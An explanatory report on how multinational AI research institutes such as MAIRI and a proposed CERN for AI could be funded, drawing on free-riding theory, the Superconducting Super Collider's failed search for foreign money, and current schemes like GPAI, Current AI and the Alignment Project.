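# Paying for a shared AI research institute: endowments, pooled funds and the problem of securing foreign government money

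## What is a shared AI research institute, and who was expected to pay for it?

A shared AI research institute is an organisation that several governments found, fund and govern together to study artificial intelligence. The idea is based on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have funded jointly since the 1950s. Advocates argue that AI needs a similar arrangement because research on large models takes data, scarce specialists and a great deal of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), and a group of countries can afford more of these than most members could alone. The host country houses the institute, and the partner countries share in the work and the results. Under the plans, the partners also share the cost.

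The American proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) sets out in some detail what the United States should spend, but gives almost no detail on what the partner countries should pay.

### What the commission asked for

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress to advise on AI, published its final report. One chapter, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, urged the United States to set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) with key allies. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, would anchor the institute, and the Departments of State and Energy could also take part. The United States would pay the start-up costs, including the purchase of a physical centre in the United States.

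In the report's *Funding Recommendation Table*, the commissioners asked Congress for $12.15 million a year for fiscal years 2022 to 2027. Of that, $10 million would go to the three agencies for research and personnel, $2 million to the National Science Foundation for infrastructure, and $150,000 to the foundation for administration. They separately asked for $11.3 million a year for a "trusted learning cloud", a shared computing and data service where American and allied researchers could work together. The two requests total $23.45 million a year, or about $141 million if both had run for all six years. They may overlap a little, since the commissioners also mentioned creating the cloud in the first request. They called every figure in the table an initial estimate.

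This was a small sum compared with others in the same table. The commissioners wanted $200 million a year to expand the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university centres inside the United States, and they wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The table covers only American appropriations and doesn't include what allies would add.

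Congress appears never to have funded MAIRI. No appropriation for it is known, and the last fiscal year in the commissioners' budget began in October 2026. The nearest thing to a successor in Congress is the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which originally included a requirement to support AI research collaborations with one or more other countries, far less than a budget for an institute. A version of the bill cleared a Senate committee in 2024, and four senators reintroduced it on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

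The shortage of money went beyond MAIRI. Federal spending on AI research was still far below the commission's $32 billion target when SCSP (2024), a think tank that grew out of the commission, reviewed it. The United States meanwhile cooperated with other governments through smaller arrangements. The federal advisory committee NAIAC (2023) listed agreements on AI with the European Union, Britain, India and Australia.

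### The ways a government can pay

Plans for shared institutes mix several kinds of payment. The differences matter because they decide who can stop the money, and when.

- Assessed contribution: a yearly payment that membership obliges a government to make, set by a formula.
- Voluntary contribution: a payment that a government may make, change or stop as it chooses.
- Earmarked contribution: a payment that the institute may spend only on purposes the giver names.
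- In-kind contribution: equipment, computing time, data or staff in place of money.
- Pooled fund: money from several governments in one account, which they spend under joint rules.
- Replenishment: a fundraising round, repeated every few years, in which governments pledge for the next period.
- Endowment: capital that an institution receives and invests, spending the returns and usually not the capital.
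- Payout rate: the share of an endowment's value that the institution spends each year.
- Sinking fund: invested capital that the institution spends down to zero over a fixed number of years.

A government pays into an endowment once, and the institute funds its work from the returns. Most of the other arrangements require someone to ask the partner governments for money again every year or every few years.

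### The Stanford plan for MAIRI's money

*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022) developed the commission's MAIRI recommendation into a blueprint. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published the paper. Christie Lawrence had also worked on the original recommendation at the commission.

The proposed institute would sit inside an established American research university. It would run its own laboratory for basic research, applied research and work on AI governance, and would also hold workshops and offer fellowships and residencies. The university would manage staff, buildings and accounts. A governing body of member governments would set broad priorities, while an independent academic committee would approve individual projects without the governing body's involvement.

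In the first stage of funding, the United States would pay to launch the institute, with the National Science Foundation as the main American contributor. Zhang and colleagues wanted a university host partly to shorten the launch, because building facilities and an administration from nothing could take years. They also thought costs could grow gradually, with researchers renting commercial cloud services at the start and the institute building its own compute later, as funding allowed.

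The American government would choose the first partner countries only after MAIRI existed. Zhang and colleagues advised against consulting too many at once, since that would slow the negotiations. They named Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom as countries with which the United States already had working ties, but did not recommend any of them. To join, a government would sign a founding agreement and commit to financial support. In return, it would get a seat on the governing body, and its researchers would get access to the laboratory, the funded projects and the training programmes.

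Each member's contribution would "likely" follow a sliding scale, in proportion to its resources, and hardware, datasets and staff would count as well as cash. This is an assessed contribution that a government can partly pay in kind. Zhang and colleagues gave neither the formula nor a total budget, so a partner government could not have worked out from the blueprint what membership would cost.

These American and foreign contributions would go into an operating fund to cover administration and overheads. The fund would also provide limited startup money for research projects, which would then need continuing support from member governments, universities, companies, foundations or nonprofits.

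Zhang and colleagues expected foreign governments to pay in three ways: grants to MAIRI itself, grants to their own researchers for travel and participation, and grants for specific projects that needed extra money. Only the grants to MAIRI would clearly help keep the institute open, because the others would go to a government's own scientists or be earmarked for projects. Depending on what the founding agreement demanded, a partner could spend a fair amount on MAIRI-related work and still leave little in the institute's operating fund.

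Zhang and colleagues raised the endowment last, in a single sentence. They said the founding members should "seriously consider" setting one up and paying into it because it could offer "longer-term stability". They did not say how large it should be or how the founders should divide the cost. Elsewhere, they suggested that endowments might appeal to foreign governments.

This sequence is in some tension with the stated aim that MAIRI be "jointly established, funded, and governed". By the time partner governments joined, the Americans would already have picked the host country and university. The blueprint also recommended that the Americans choose the institute's chair, on the grounds that they would have paid to set it up.

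### Three legal forms, and why the authors passed over the endowed one

An institute also needs a legal form, which limits who can fund it and on what conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared three forms that the American government already used.

They chose a research centre under a cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, but the foundation expects to be substantially involved. It reviews the centre every year and monitors its performance, but it does not own the facilities, and the centre chooses its own staff. The National AI Research Institutes work this way. Each gets up to $4 million a year for up to five years, and can then compete for another five. There were 18 when the blueprint came out, and NITRD's *FY25 National AI Institutes*, an annual federal status report, puts the number at 25. The commission's $12.15 million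 a year would have paid for about three.

The foundation already uses ordinary grants to support at least one international institute, the Banff International Research Station, a mathematics centre that the American, Canadian and Mexican governments fund together. Banff shows that several governments can sustain a shared centre with separate national grants. Together, the three governments gave it $10–12 million over five years, which is the usual scale for such funding. Zhang and colleagues accepted that small awards can limit what such a centre does.

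The federal government owns each federally funded research and development center and contracts with a university, a nonprofit or a company to run it. These centres tend to get large sums for long periods. For example, SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford runs for the Department of Energy, received $1.73 billion over five years. In fiscal 2020 the 42 centres performed $15.4 billion of federal research, about a tenth of the government's total. They are slow to create because they fall under federal purchasing rules, and the organisation that runs one may have to set up a separate subsidiary to avoid conflicts of interest. They also suit foreign partners poorly, because the main client is always the American government, foreign researchers may not be able to see agency data, and foreign money has to come in through whatever contracts the sponsoring agency allows.

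The remaining form was the binational foundation, a grant-making body that two governments set up together. The two countries pay equal amounts into an endowment, and the yearly income covers both the grants and the running costs. A board with equal numbers from each side decides on policy and finance. The United States had four such foundations, three with Israel and one with India. They are cheap to run and need no new appropriation each year as long as the income holds up. But Zhang and colleagues worried that research costs can outgrow investment income, and that a government has little say over the pace of work once it has handed over its capital. These foundations give grants to scientists elsewhere, whereas MAIRI was to have its own laboratory.

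They then judged the three forms by whether the United States could sustain its funding, how soon the institute could open, and how well it could attract foreign support and money. They gave speed heavy weight because the commission had stressed it. They thought an endowment might be the fastest route, but the government would lose control of the timetable. They recommended the cooperative agreement because it was nearly as quick and kept Congress in charge. They also suggested that a mature MAIRI might become a federally funded center.

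Zhang and colleagues found that every form could accept payments from other governments, and that endowment funds "offer the fewest barriers to international involvement". They still preferred a form that suited American needs for speed and oversight, which is reasonable in a paper written to persuade Congress. Someone who cared most about securing foreign contributions could use the same comparison to argue for an endowment.

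I would not lean too hard on the ranking in either direction.

 

Zhang and colleagues compared the three forms using informed judgement and little measurement. They noted a "dearth of detailed information" about how well any of the forms works, and relied on budget requests, annual reports and calls for proposals. The National AI Research Institutes were too new for anyone to weigh their costs against their results.

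### From millions to tens of billions

Zhang and colleagues cited CERN as an example of what countries can gain by sharing costs, but said they did not envision science on that scale for MAIRI. Later advocates have used CERN as their model.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published the most fully costed version in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI*, by Alex Petropoulos and four co-authors, describes an institution that would do basic research on making AI systems reliable and also build advanced general-purpose systems. The paper puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, a figure from the think tank's 2024 report. That averages at least €10 billion a year, more than four hundred times what the American commission wanted for MAIRI and its cloud together.

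Most of the difference is hardware, since about €25 billion of the total would go into data centres. MAIRI's researchers could have started on rented machines because nobody expected them to train the world's largest models, whereas Petropoulos and his co-authors want an institution that could one day work on the most advanced systems.

Under the proposal, most of the early money would come from firm commitments made in advance. The European Union would contribute from its long-term budget, national governments would pay substantial sums, and countries that host a site might pay extra, for example by financing their own infrastructure. Some private partners, such as data-centre operators or drug and chip companies that need secure computing, would also invest at the start. Less predictable income would come later from companies that sponsor particular programmes, from licences for the institution's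 models and from renting out spare compute. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, compared six existing models. Petropoulos and his co-authors then favoured a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between public and private funders, partly because it could be set up quickly. They noted that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed. A treaty organisation like the original CERN would probably take years.

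In November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) extended the discussion beyond Europe. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, want "AI bridge powers" to develop frontier models together so that they do not have to depend on American or Chinese ones. Bridge powers are countries with good researchers, data and some compute, but without the scale to keep up with the United States and China alone.

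Abecassis and colleagues give no total budget. They say the infrastructure will take "tens of billions", and they project that a leading compute cluster, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028. They project that the cost of a single leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period. These projections extend past growth rates, and the authors warn that they should be treated with caution. Governments are already paying for part of what the plan needs, since it draws on European supercomputers and AI data centres to which the EU has committed more than €20 billion.

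Members would contribute money, compute, data or talent, and each country's access and licensing rights could scale with its contribution. The proposal does not name a host. It calls for a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so some governments would pay for buildings in other countries.

| | MAIRI | CERN for AI | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | NSCAI; Zhang and colleagues | CFG | Abecassis and colleagues |
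| Purpose | Joint basic, applied and governance research | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, including advanced systems | Frontier models independent of the US and China |
| Size | $12.15 million a year, plus $11.3 million a year for a cloud (US share only) | €30–35 billion over three years | No total; "tens of billions" for infrastructure |
| Host | A university in the United States | Europe, with a central hub and several compute sites | Not named; a few core facilities |
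| Expected payers | United States first, then partner governments; project sponsors | EU, member governments, private partners | Member governments, in cash and in kind |

The United States was MAIRI's host and first payer, so a partner government could at least assume that the opening costs would be covered. In the later plans, the United States is outside the founding group, and one aim is to depend on it less. No single government replaces it as first payer, so the members would have to agree on how to divide much larger costs before anything opened.

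Neither of the later groups proposes an endowment, but Petropoulos and his co-authors say that their first €35 billion could not sustain the institution indefinitely. They estimate that an AI chip lasts four years on average. Members would therefore have to start paying for replacement chips soon after they finished paying for the first data centres.

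## Why is it hard to get foreign governments to pay?

A government may want a shared institute to exist and still be better off if other countries pay for it. Research is prone to this free-riding because laboratories publish much of what they find, and scientists in countries that paid nothing can read the papers.

### Free-riding between countries

The usual starting point is the model in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), which was built to explain why NATO's large members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the small ones. It treats deterrence as a public good: an alliance cannot easily withhold it from a member that has not paid, and protecting one more member costs little. Each government weighs the full cost of extra defence against only its own share of the benefit. In the simplest version, a large country, Big Atlantis, buys as much defence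 as it would have bought alone. That is already more than its small ally, Little Atlantis, would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. Big Atlantis bears a larger share of the cost than of the benefit, and the two countries together buy less defence than would be worth their while.

The same reasoning applies to a research institute. Suppose one costs $1.50, and each dollar it spends is worth $0.80 to country A, $0.40 to country B and $0.30 to country C. Together they gain $1.50 from every dollar, so the institute is worth building. But none of them will build it alone, because each would get back less than it spent, so they need a deal. If they split the cost in proportion to their gains, A pays $0.80, B pays $0.40 and C pays $0.30, and each gains more than it pays.

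If A hosts the institute, local jobs and the talent that moves there raise A's gain to $1.10 per dollar. A will then pay the whole $1.50 if it has to, because it gets $1.65 back. B and C receive $0.60 and $0.45 without paying.

| Country | Net gain if nobody has a host's advantage and all three pay | Net gain if A hosts and pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| B | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| C | $0.15 | $0.45 |

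B and C each do three times as well by waiting for A as they did under the deal. Once A became the host, B lost its reason to pay, which was that there might be no institute if it refused. A could threaten to walk away unless the others contribute, but they know that A would lose by doing so. Olson and Zeckhauser thought large allies were generally in this position, because the country that values the shared good most loses the most by withholding its own payment.

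MAIRI's planners put the United States in A's place, since it would pay to open the institute and invite partners only afterwards. A government invited at that point knows that the institute will open whether or not it pays. It would still lose the benefits of membership by staying out, but Zhang and colleagues also wanted MAIRI to commit to open data, which is good for science and makes free-riding easier. Pledges that bind only if every country signs would restore some of the pressure to pay, but they would also slow the institute's start.

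The evidence for the model is decent but not overwhelming. Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between national income and the share of it spent on defence among 14 NATO members in 1964. Large countries also did better at meeting their United Nations quotas. For foreign aid, the correlation was strong in one set of figures but weaker and statistically insignificant in another. Olson and Zeckhauser suspected that donors were partly buying private benefits, since many gave mainly to their own past or present colonies. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) reviews evidence against the model. It also treats the meaning of the charge that America's allies free-ride as still unclear.

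Private benefits matter a good deal for research. A country that helps to fund a laboratory can get training for its scientists and orders for its companies, and nobody else gets these for free. Under the model, then, partners may still pay, but they'll bargain hardest over the benefits they can keep to themselves.

### What the United States asked for in Texas

The United States has fairly limited experience with large projects that several countries fund and build together, according to *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration*. The best-documented failure is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with an 87-kilometre ring that the Department of Energy began building south of Dallas.

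The Americans made the main decisions before they had partners. A design team produced a full design and cost estimate in 1986, and President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) describes the project as a deliberate attempt to restore American leadership in a field where Europe was pulling ahead. In Riordan's view, other countries could only have joined as junior partners.

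In November 1988 the department chose the Texas site from 43 proposals. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) reports that one of the others was for a ring that would have crossed from upstate New York into Canada and run on cheap Canadian electricity. A department official turned down this offer of foreign help because the site would have had an unfair advantage over those within a single US state.

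Its budget request for fiscal 1989 had already assumed that American states and foreign governments would pay $1.8 billion, about a third of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, warned in *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988) that foreign governments seemed unlikely to contribute as much as the department assumed. The estimated cost then rose from $5.3 billion to $8.25 billion, and in January 1991 the department set a target of $1.7 billion from abroad. It also wanted up to $500 million more for the detectors.

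At the end of 1992, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) checked how much foreign funding the collider had secured. *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) gives the amounts under agreement, India's pledge, and the most that the Russian and Chinese agreements could yield. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) listed the sums the Department of Energy hoped to get from Japan, Canada and South Korea.

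| Country | Sought or offered | Under agreement, September 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $1,355 million | None |
| Russia | Up to $63.2 million | $9.3 million |
| India | $50 million | $1.0 million |
| Canada | $50 million | None |
| China | Up to $36.4 million | $4.5 million |
| South Korea | $32 million | None |

The agreements came to about $15 million, less than 1% of the target, and the foreign laboratories had completed only $3.6 million of the work. None of the $15 million was cash, and the department was paying the laboratories for some of the work. It paid Russian and Chinese laboratories up to half of what it thought a component would cost in the United States, and counted the rest as a contribution. For one Chinese component that it estimated would cost $7.7 million in the United States, the department agreed to pay $3.2 million and recorded a Chinese contribution of $4.5 million.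 Across all the agreements, it had promised to pay its contributors $8.8 million.

Congress, meanwhile, kept funding the collider, and had provided about $1.3 billion by April 1992. That month, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) argued that the more the United States invested, the more likely it was to continue even if no other country contributed. Country A is in the same position. Any foreign ministry could have drawn this conclusion and waited, although the officials GAO interviewed gave other reasons for holding back.

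### Why the partners held back

South Korea's negotiators wanted a fair return, often called *juste retour*, which means that a country should get back about what it puts in, through contracts, jobs or grants. They offered 240 person-years of scientific and technical staff, which the department valued at $30 million, and said Korea would benefit from the training. The department wanted hardware and proposed that Korea donate a set of magnets worth $40–50 million. Korean companies said they might donate a prototype if the Americans paid for the rest or guaranteed them a chance to bid for the contract. The department refused both, and by November 1992 GAO found the talks at an impasse.

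The host also wants contracts for its own companies. The Congressional Budget Office noted that buying magnets from abroad would leave American manufacturers with fewer new skills, but that "buy-national" rules might make foreign contributions impossible to obtain. The collider's chief supporter in the Senate came from Louisiana, where General Dynamics was equipping a huge factory to make magnets. A host will find it hard to offer partners a fair return in contracts when its own politicians want the work done at home. An AI institute has less contract work to share than an accelerator. Most of the cash that a partner paid into MAIRI's operating fund would have been spent at the institute's American host university.

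The department needed more than $1 billion from Japan, which was partly concerned about control. The two governments didn't start a joint working group until January 1992, three years after the site was chosen. The Japanese were studying, among other questions, whether the collider could become an international project rather than an American one. With the design complete and the tunnel under way in Texas, there can't have been much left for them to shape. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving MAIRI's research priorities for the members to set jointly, though the Americans would already have settled much else.

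Japanese officials also told GAO that they would need to see strong support from both the administration and Congress before they contributed. But in 1990 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that capped federal spending at $5 billion and required foreign governments to cover 20% of the cost. So each side was waiting for the other to commit, and Congress could reconsider every year when it voted on the budget. The partners' yearly budgets were an obstacle too. Korea's 1993 budget had no money for even the prototype magnet. MAIRI would have run into the same difficulty, because a partner government could reasonably have seen Congress's control over the money as a risk.

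Western European governments were putting most of their physics money into CERN, which was planning a rival collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), so the department expected little or nothing from them. Other countries' budgets were small beside the request. Japan spent roughly $210 million on particle physics in 1987, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so the department was asking for more than six years' worth of that spending. Any large Japanese contribution would have had to come from outside the physics budget, where it would compete with everything else. A shared AI institute would face at least as many competitors for funding, because governments have many ways to spend AI research money at home. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues cited more than 700 national AI policy initiatives in 60 countries and territories and the European Union.

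Security is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for particle physics, where the aim is to publish. Zhang and colleagues suggested giving different groups of researchers different levels of access to data if MAIRI ever became a federally funded center. Even in the more open form they preferred, researchers would have to make extra disclosures, pass some background screening and use pre-approved computing infrastructure. They wanted the work to be unclassified so that foreigners could take part, and accepted that this might rule out some questions on which allies would like to cooperate. A partner might therefore pay for an institute and find that its own scientists couldn't use the most valuable material. The evidence for this obstacle is weaker than for the others, because it comes from the planners' expectations rather than from a case where a government refused to pay.

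### How much the missing money counted in 1993

In early 1993 the department told Congress that it could count on only about $400 million from abroad. GAO's *Federal Research* put the resulting gap at $1.3 billion, to be filled by American taxpayers. A later GAO statement, also titled *Federal Research*, estimated that the total cost had passed $11 billion.

The new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. Riordan found the memos about it in Clinton's presidential library in 2014. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might give the impression that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. According to Physics Today, Reagan and Bush had not asked their Japanese counterparts directly either. Congress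 cancelled the project in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion.

The lack of foreign money was one cause among several and probably not the largest. Physics Today reported that the main reason for most members of Congress was the $11 billion price. Many of them had just won election on promises to cut the deficit. GAO and the department's own inspector general had also criticised the project's management, and politicians from states that lost the contest for the site had turned against it. The estimated cost rose by at least $2.75 billion between January 1991 and the middle of 1993, about twice the gap in foreign funding, so the American share would have grown even if every partner had paid in full.

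The lack of foreign partners may have hurt the project more politically than financially. Riordan names the lack of significant foreign contributions as one of the three main reasons the project was cancelled, along with cost overruns and the end of the Cold War, and thinks $1 billion from Japan might have reassured the House enough to save it. Senator Bennett Johnston, the project's leading advocate, said Congress might have found it affordable with foreign help, though he had an interest in blaming someone other than its managers.

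Two days before the House voted to cancel the collider, it voted to keep the International Space Station by a margin of one. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) argues that the station's scientific case was rather weak and its costs were climbing, but that existing US agreements with other countries helped to protect it. Almost anything could have decided so close a vote, but the comparison suggests that early partners are worth having for more than their money, because a legislature finds it harder to break a promise to other governments than to cancel a project of its own.

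### Governments that do pay for laboratories abroad

Governments do pay for research in other countries, sometimes even after the host has decided to go ahead. Germany announced in the 1980s that it would build HERA, an accelerator in Hamburg, and then invited other countries to help. According to *Particle Physics in International Collaboration*, Italy built three kilometres of superconducting magnets, and Canada, France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States supplied other substantial parts.

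This doesn't fit the simple free-riding model, which predicts that Germany would pay for everything. Partners probably contributed because they got a fair return. They made the components at home, so most of the money stayed with their own firms and laboratories, and their physicists got a machine to use. Countries that had helped little with construction could still join the experiments, but they later had to pay some of the running costs. An AI institute could accept donated computing time or data in the same way, but it would be harder to cover salaries and electricity with contributions in kind.

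CERN is the bigger exception, since its members pay in cash every year. It began differently from the Texas project. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (Schopper, 2015) explains that particle physics needed machines no single European state could manage, and that European states could compete with the United States only by pooling their efforts. Schopper ran CERN in the 1980s, so he is not neutral, but the point is hard to dispute. In terms of the three-country example, no country A would have paid for everything if the others held out.

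CERN's members also get substantial benefits that they can keep for themselves. CERN has about 11,000 outside users and employs only about 100 research physicists, so visiting teams do most of the science and take it back to their universities. The relevant ministries represent member governments on CERN's governing council, which usually decides by consensus. The LHC's cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The council dealt with the overruns, and unlike the Texas collider, the project never faced a yearly vote on its survival.

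CERN's contribution formula, which depends on national income, also helps. Olson and Zeckhauser expected free-riding to fade when members split the cost of each additional unit by agreed percentages. They found some support for this in NATO's shared depots and pipelines, which the allies paid for in this way. Smaller countries tended to give up a larger share of their income for these facilities than big ones did. The facilities also brought business to the countries where NATO built them, so the formula may not fully explain this pattern. In the three-country example, such a rule would cost B about $0.27 for each dollar the institute spent and bring it $0.40 in benefits.

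CERN also had to persuade governments outside its membership to support the LHC, but it took the steps in a different order from the Americans. In December 1994 its council approved a plan that members could afford, under which the collider would start at reduced energy and reach full energy only in 2008. Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States made commitments before the council gave its final approval in 1996, and their money allowed CERN to go straight to the full design. Each government could see what its contribution would change. A participant recalls in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that Japan gave 300 million Swiss francs and suggested that CERN spend it in Japan. Japanese industry got orders for part of the superconducting cable.

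The United States agreed to contribute $500 million to the LHC, more than thirty times what it had lined up from abroad for its own collider by September 1992. The Congressional Budget Office had noted in 1988 that American physicists could use the LHC whether or not their government paid. But cancelling the American collider had freed money in the physics budget, and Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory near Chicago, already had the facilities to build magnets. The terms of the contribution kept much of the work in the United States.

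CERN is a weaker precedent for MAIRI than for the larger AI plans that came later. The United States could easily have paid for MAIRI by itself, and every potential partner would have known it. No European government is likely to pay by itself for the proposed CERN for AI, so each member's refusal would matter, as it did when CERN began. The sums are also large enough to compete directly with what those governments want to spend on AI at home.

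## What have governments paid into joint AI research so far?

The main joint AI research schemes that governments have started since 2019 nominally total about $570 million. An unknown but probably large part of that comes from companies and foundations, and governments spend much of the rest at home or through the EU's common budget. Only a few small payments clearly went from one national government to a fund or office in another country.

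The total also mixes money that has been announced, committed and paid. An announcement means only that a government intends to pay. A budget, a law or a signed agreement turns that intention into a commitment, and an institution can't spend the money until it arrives. Officials often say "committed" when they mean "announced", so most of the figures are best read as upper limits.

### The Global Partnership on AI

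The oldest of these schemes is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France began planning in 2018 to bring governments and outside experts together to work on responsible uses of AI. In September 2019 the Government of Canada (2019) promised up to C$10 million over five years for a GPAI centre in Montreal. Quebec had already awarded C$5 million to Montréal International, the city's investment agency, to create or attract an international AI organisation. The announcement included no money from foreign governments.

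Canada and Quebec were fairly open about what they expected in return. The centre's mission included finding ways to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise AI, and Quebec had long wanted an international AI organisation in Montreal. Google later promised $2.7 million from its charitable arm to the Montreal centre and two other Canadian institutes, in *New research grants to bolster Canada’s AI ecosystem*.

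France pays for a centre in Paris at Inria, its national computing research institute, and Japan pays for one in Tokyo at NICT, which studies communications technology. In a paper on its future, GPAI (2024) confirmed that each country would keep funding its own centre directly. The French and Japanese amounts don't appear to be public.

The money that crossed borders went mainly to GPAI's secretariat. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does policy research, hosted the secretariat in Paris. Members contributed €54,000 each, apparently per year. Even this small arrangement was hard to renew. The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and GPAI's members spent that year trying and failing to negotiate a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months, and a working group that began with 18 members met five times to look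 for a permanent solution.

The group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's own AI work, and GPAI chose the merger. Under the plan, the OECD's core budget would cover most of the secretariat's cost, and members that don't pay into that budget would owe €20,000 a year at first. The OECD has 38 member countries and the merged partnership has 44, so about six would owe the fee, for a total of roughly €120,000 a year. The plan also meant that members didn't have to negotiate a separate funding agreement. GPAI did not explain why the 2023 talks failed, and control may have been as much of an issue as money.

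The national funding has at least lasted. All three centres are still running, and the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine projects for 2026, including a mentoring programme for AI teams, a guide to sharing government data and a network of laboratories that study AI at work. Members can join a project's committee or try out its tools, and the OECD mentions no charge for this, so members can easily benefit without helping to pay for the work.

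### Current AI

The largest of the funds is Current AI, a nonprofit that pays for open datasets, tools and other infrastructure. It is closer to a grant-maker than to a laboratory. It launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), described a $400 million investment from the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies. The private funders included Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* names Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria among the other governments.

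France gave €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is about $115 million at the exchange rate of late 2025, or a little over a quarter of the $400 million total. No breakdown of the remaining $285 million or so appears to be public. Germany may have pledged tens of millions or almost nothing, and another government would want to know the amount before deciding whether to join.

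Commitments to Current AI have barely changed since its launch. By mid-2026 they stood at just over $400 million, against a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI had recently made its first grants to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. These totalled $3.2 million, less than 1% of what its funders have promised.

Besides making grants, Current AI has worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 languages, and has launched an open chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks. When a reporter asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, replied that scale is not always the right measure. That may be true of the projects, but the first grants are its only spending for which the amount is public.

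In *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Kahn (2025) reported the launch of Current AI for Fortune and described its founders as joining forces to "endow" it. "Endow" can simply mean giving money to start something, and probably does here. Nothing public suggests that Current AI has invested $400 million and funds its work from the returns.

### The Alignment Project

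The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, set up a smaller fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It gives grants for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control.

The fund opened with £15.9 million. Canada's AI safety institute contributed C$1 million through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The Government of Canada (2025) valued the whole fund at C$29 million, so the Canadian share was a little over 3%.

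In February 2026 new partners brought the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That was a fifth of the new total and about ten times what Canada had paid. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller funders also joined then, for amounts that don't appear to be public. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had already joined. Without a figure for the British government's contribution, there is no way to tell whether taxpayers or AI companies are paying for most of the fund.

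Partner countries can get money back from the fund. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards in eight countries, each between £50,000 and £1 million. One winner is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. Canada's C$1 million contribution was worth about £550,000, so if LawZero's grant was close to the maximum, Canada has received more than it contributed. South Korea wanted roughly this kind of fair return from the Texas collider, though there is no sign that LawZero's award was part of a bargain.

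All the contributions are voluntary, so no contributor has to pay again. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government promised a second round in the summer of 2026. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the site, expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had planned around the second round would have had to look for other funding. The institute gives no reason for the change, which may be unrelated to a shortage of money.

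The wider network of government AI safety institutes has raised less. At its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and foundations announced about $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. They made separate national and private commitments and did not create a common fund.

### RAISE and the "CERN for AI"

The EU's scheme differs from all of these because no single government can decide to stop paying for it. The European Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a pilot in November 2025. The Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) describes it as a "virtual institute" with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. EU members pay into the common budget largely according to national income, and they settle its main amounts for seven years at a time. A government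 that dislikes RAISE cannot hold back its share, and in this one respect RAISE is quite like CERN.

Most of the €107 million has probably not reached researchers yet, because the EU normally allows itself eight months after a call's deadline to sign the grants. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes the pilot as five topics in the EU's 2026–27 research programme, for which research groups compete. One call, for networks of research groups, closed on 21 April 2026, according to HaDEA's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025). Welcomeurope's *HORIZON EUROPE* gives the call's budget as €27.8 million.

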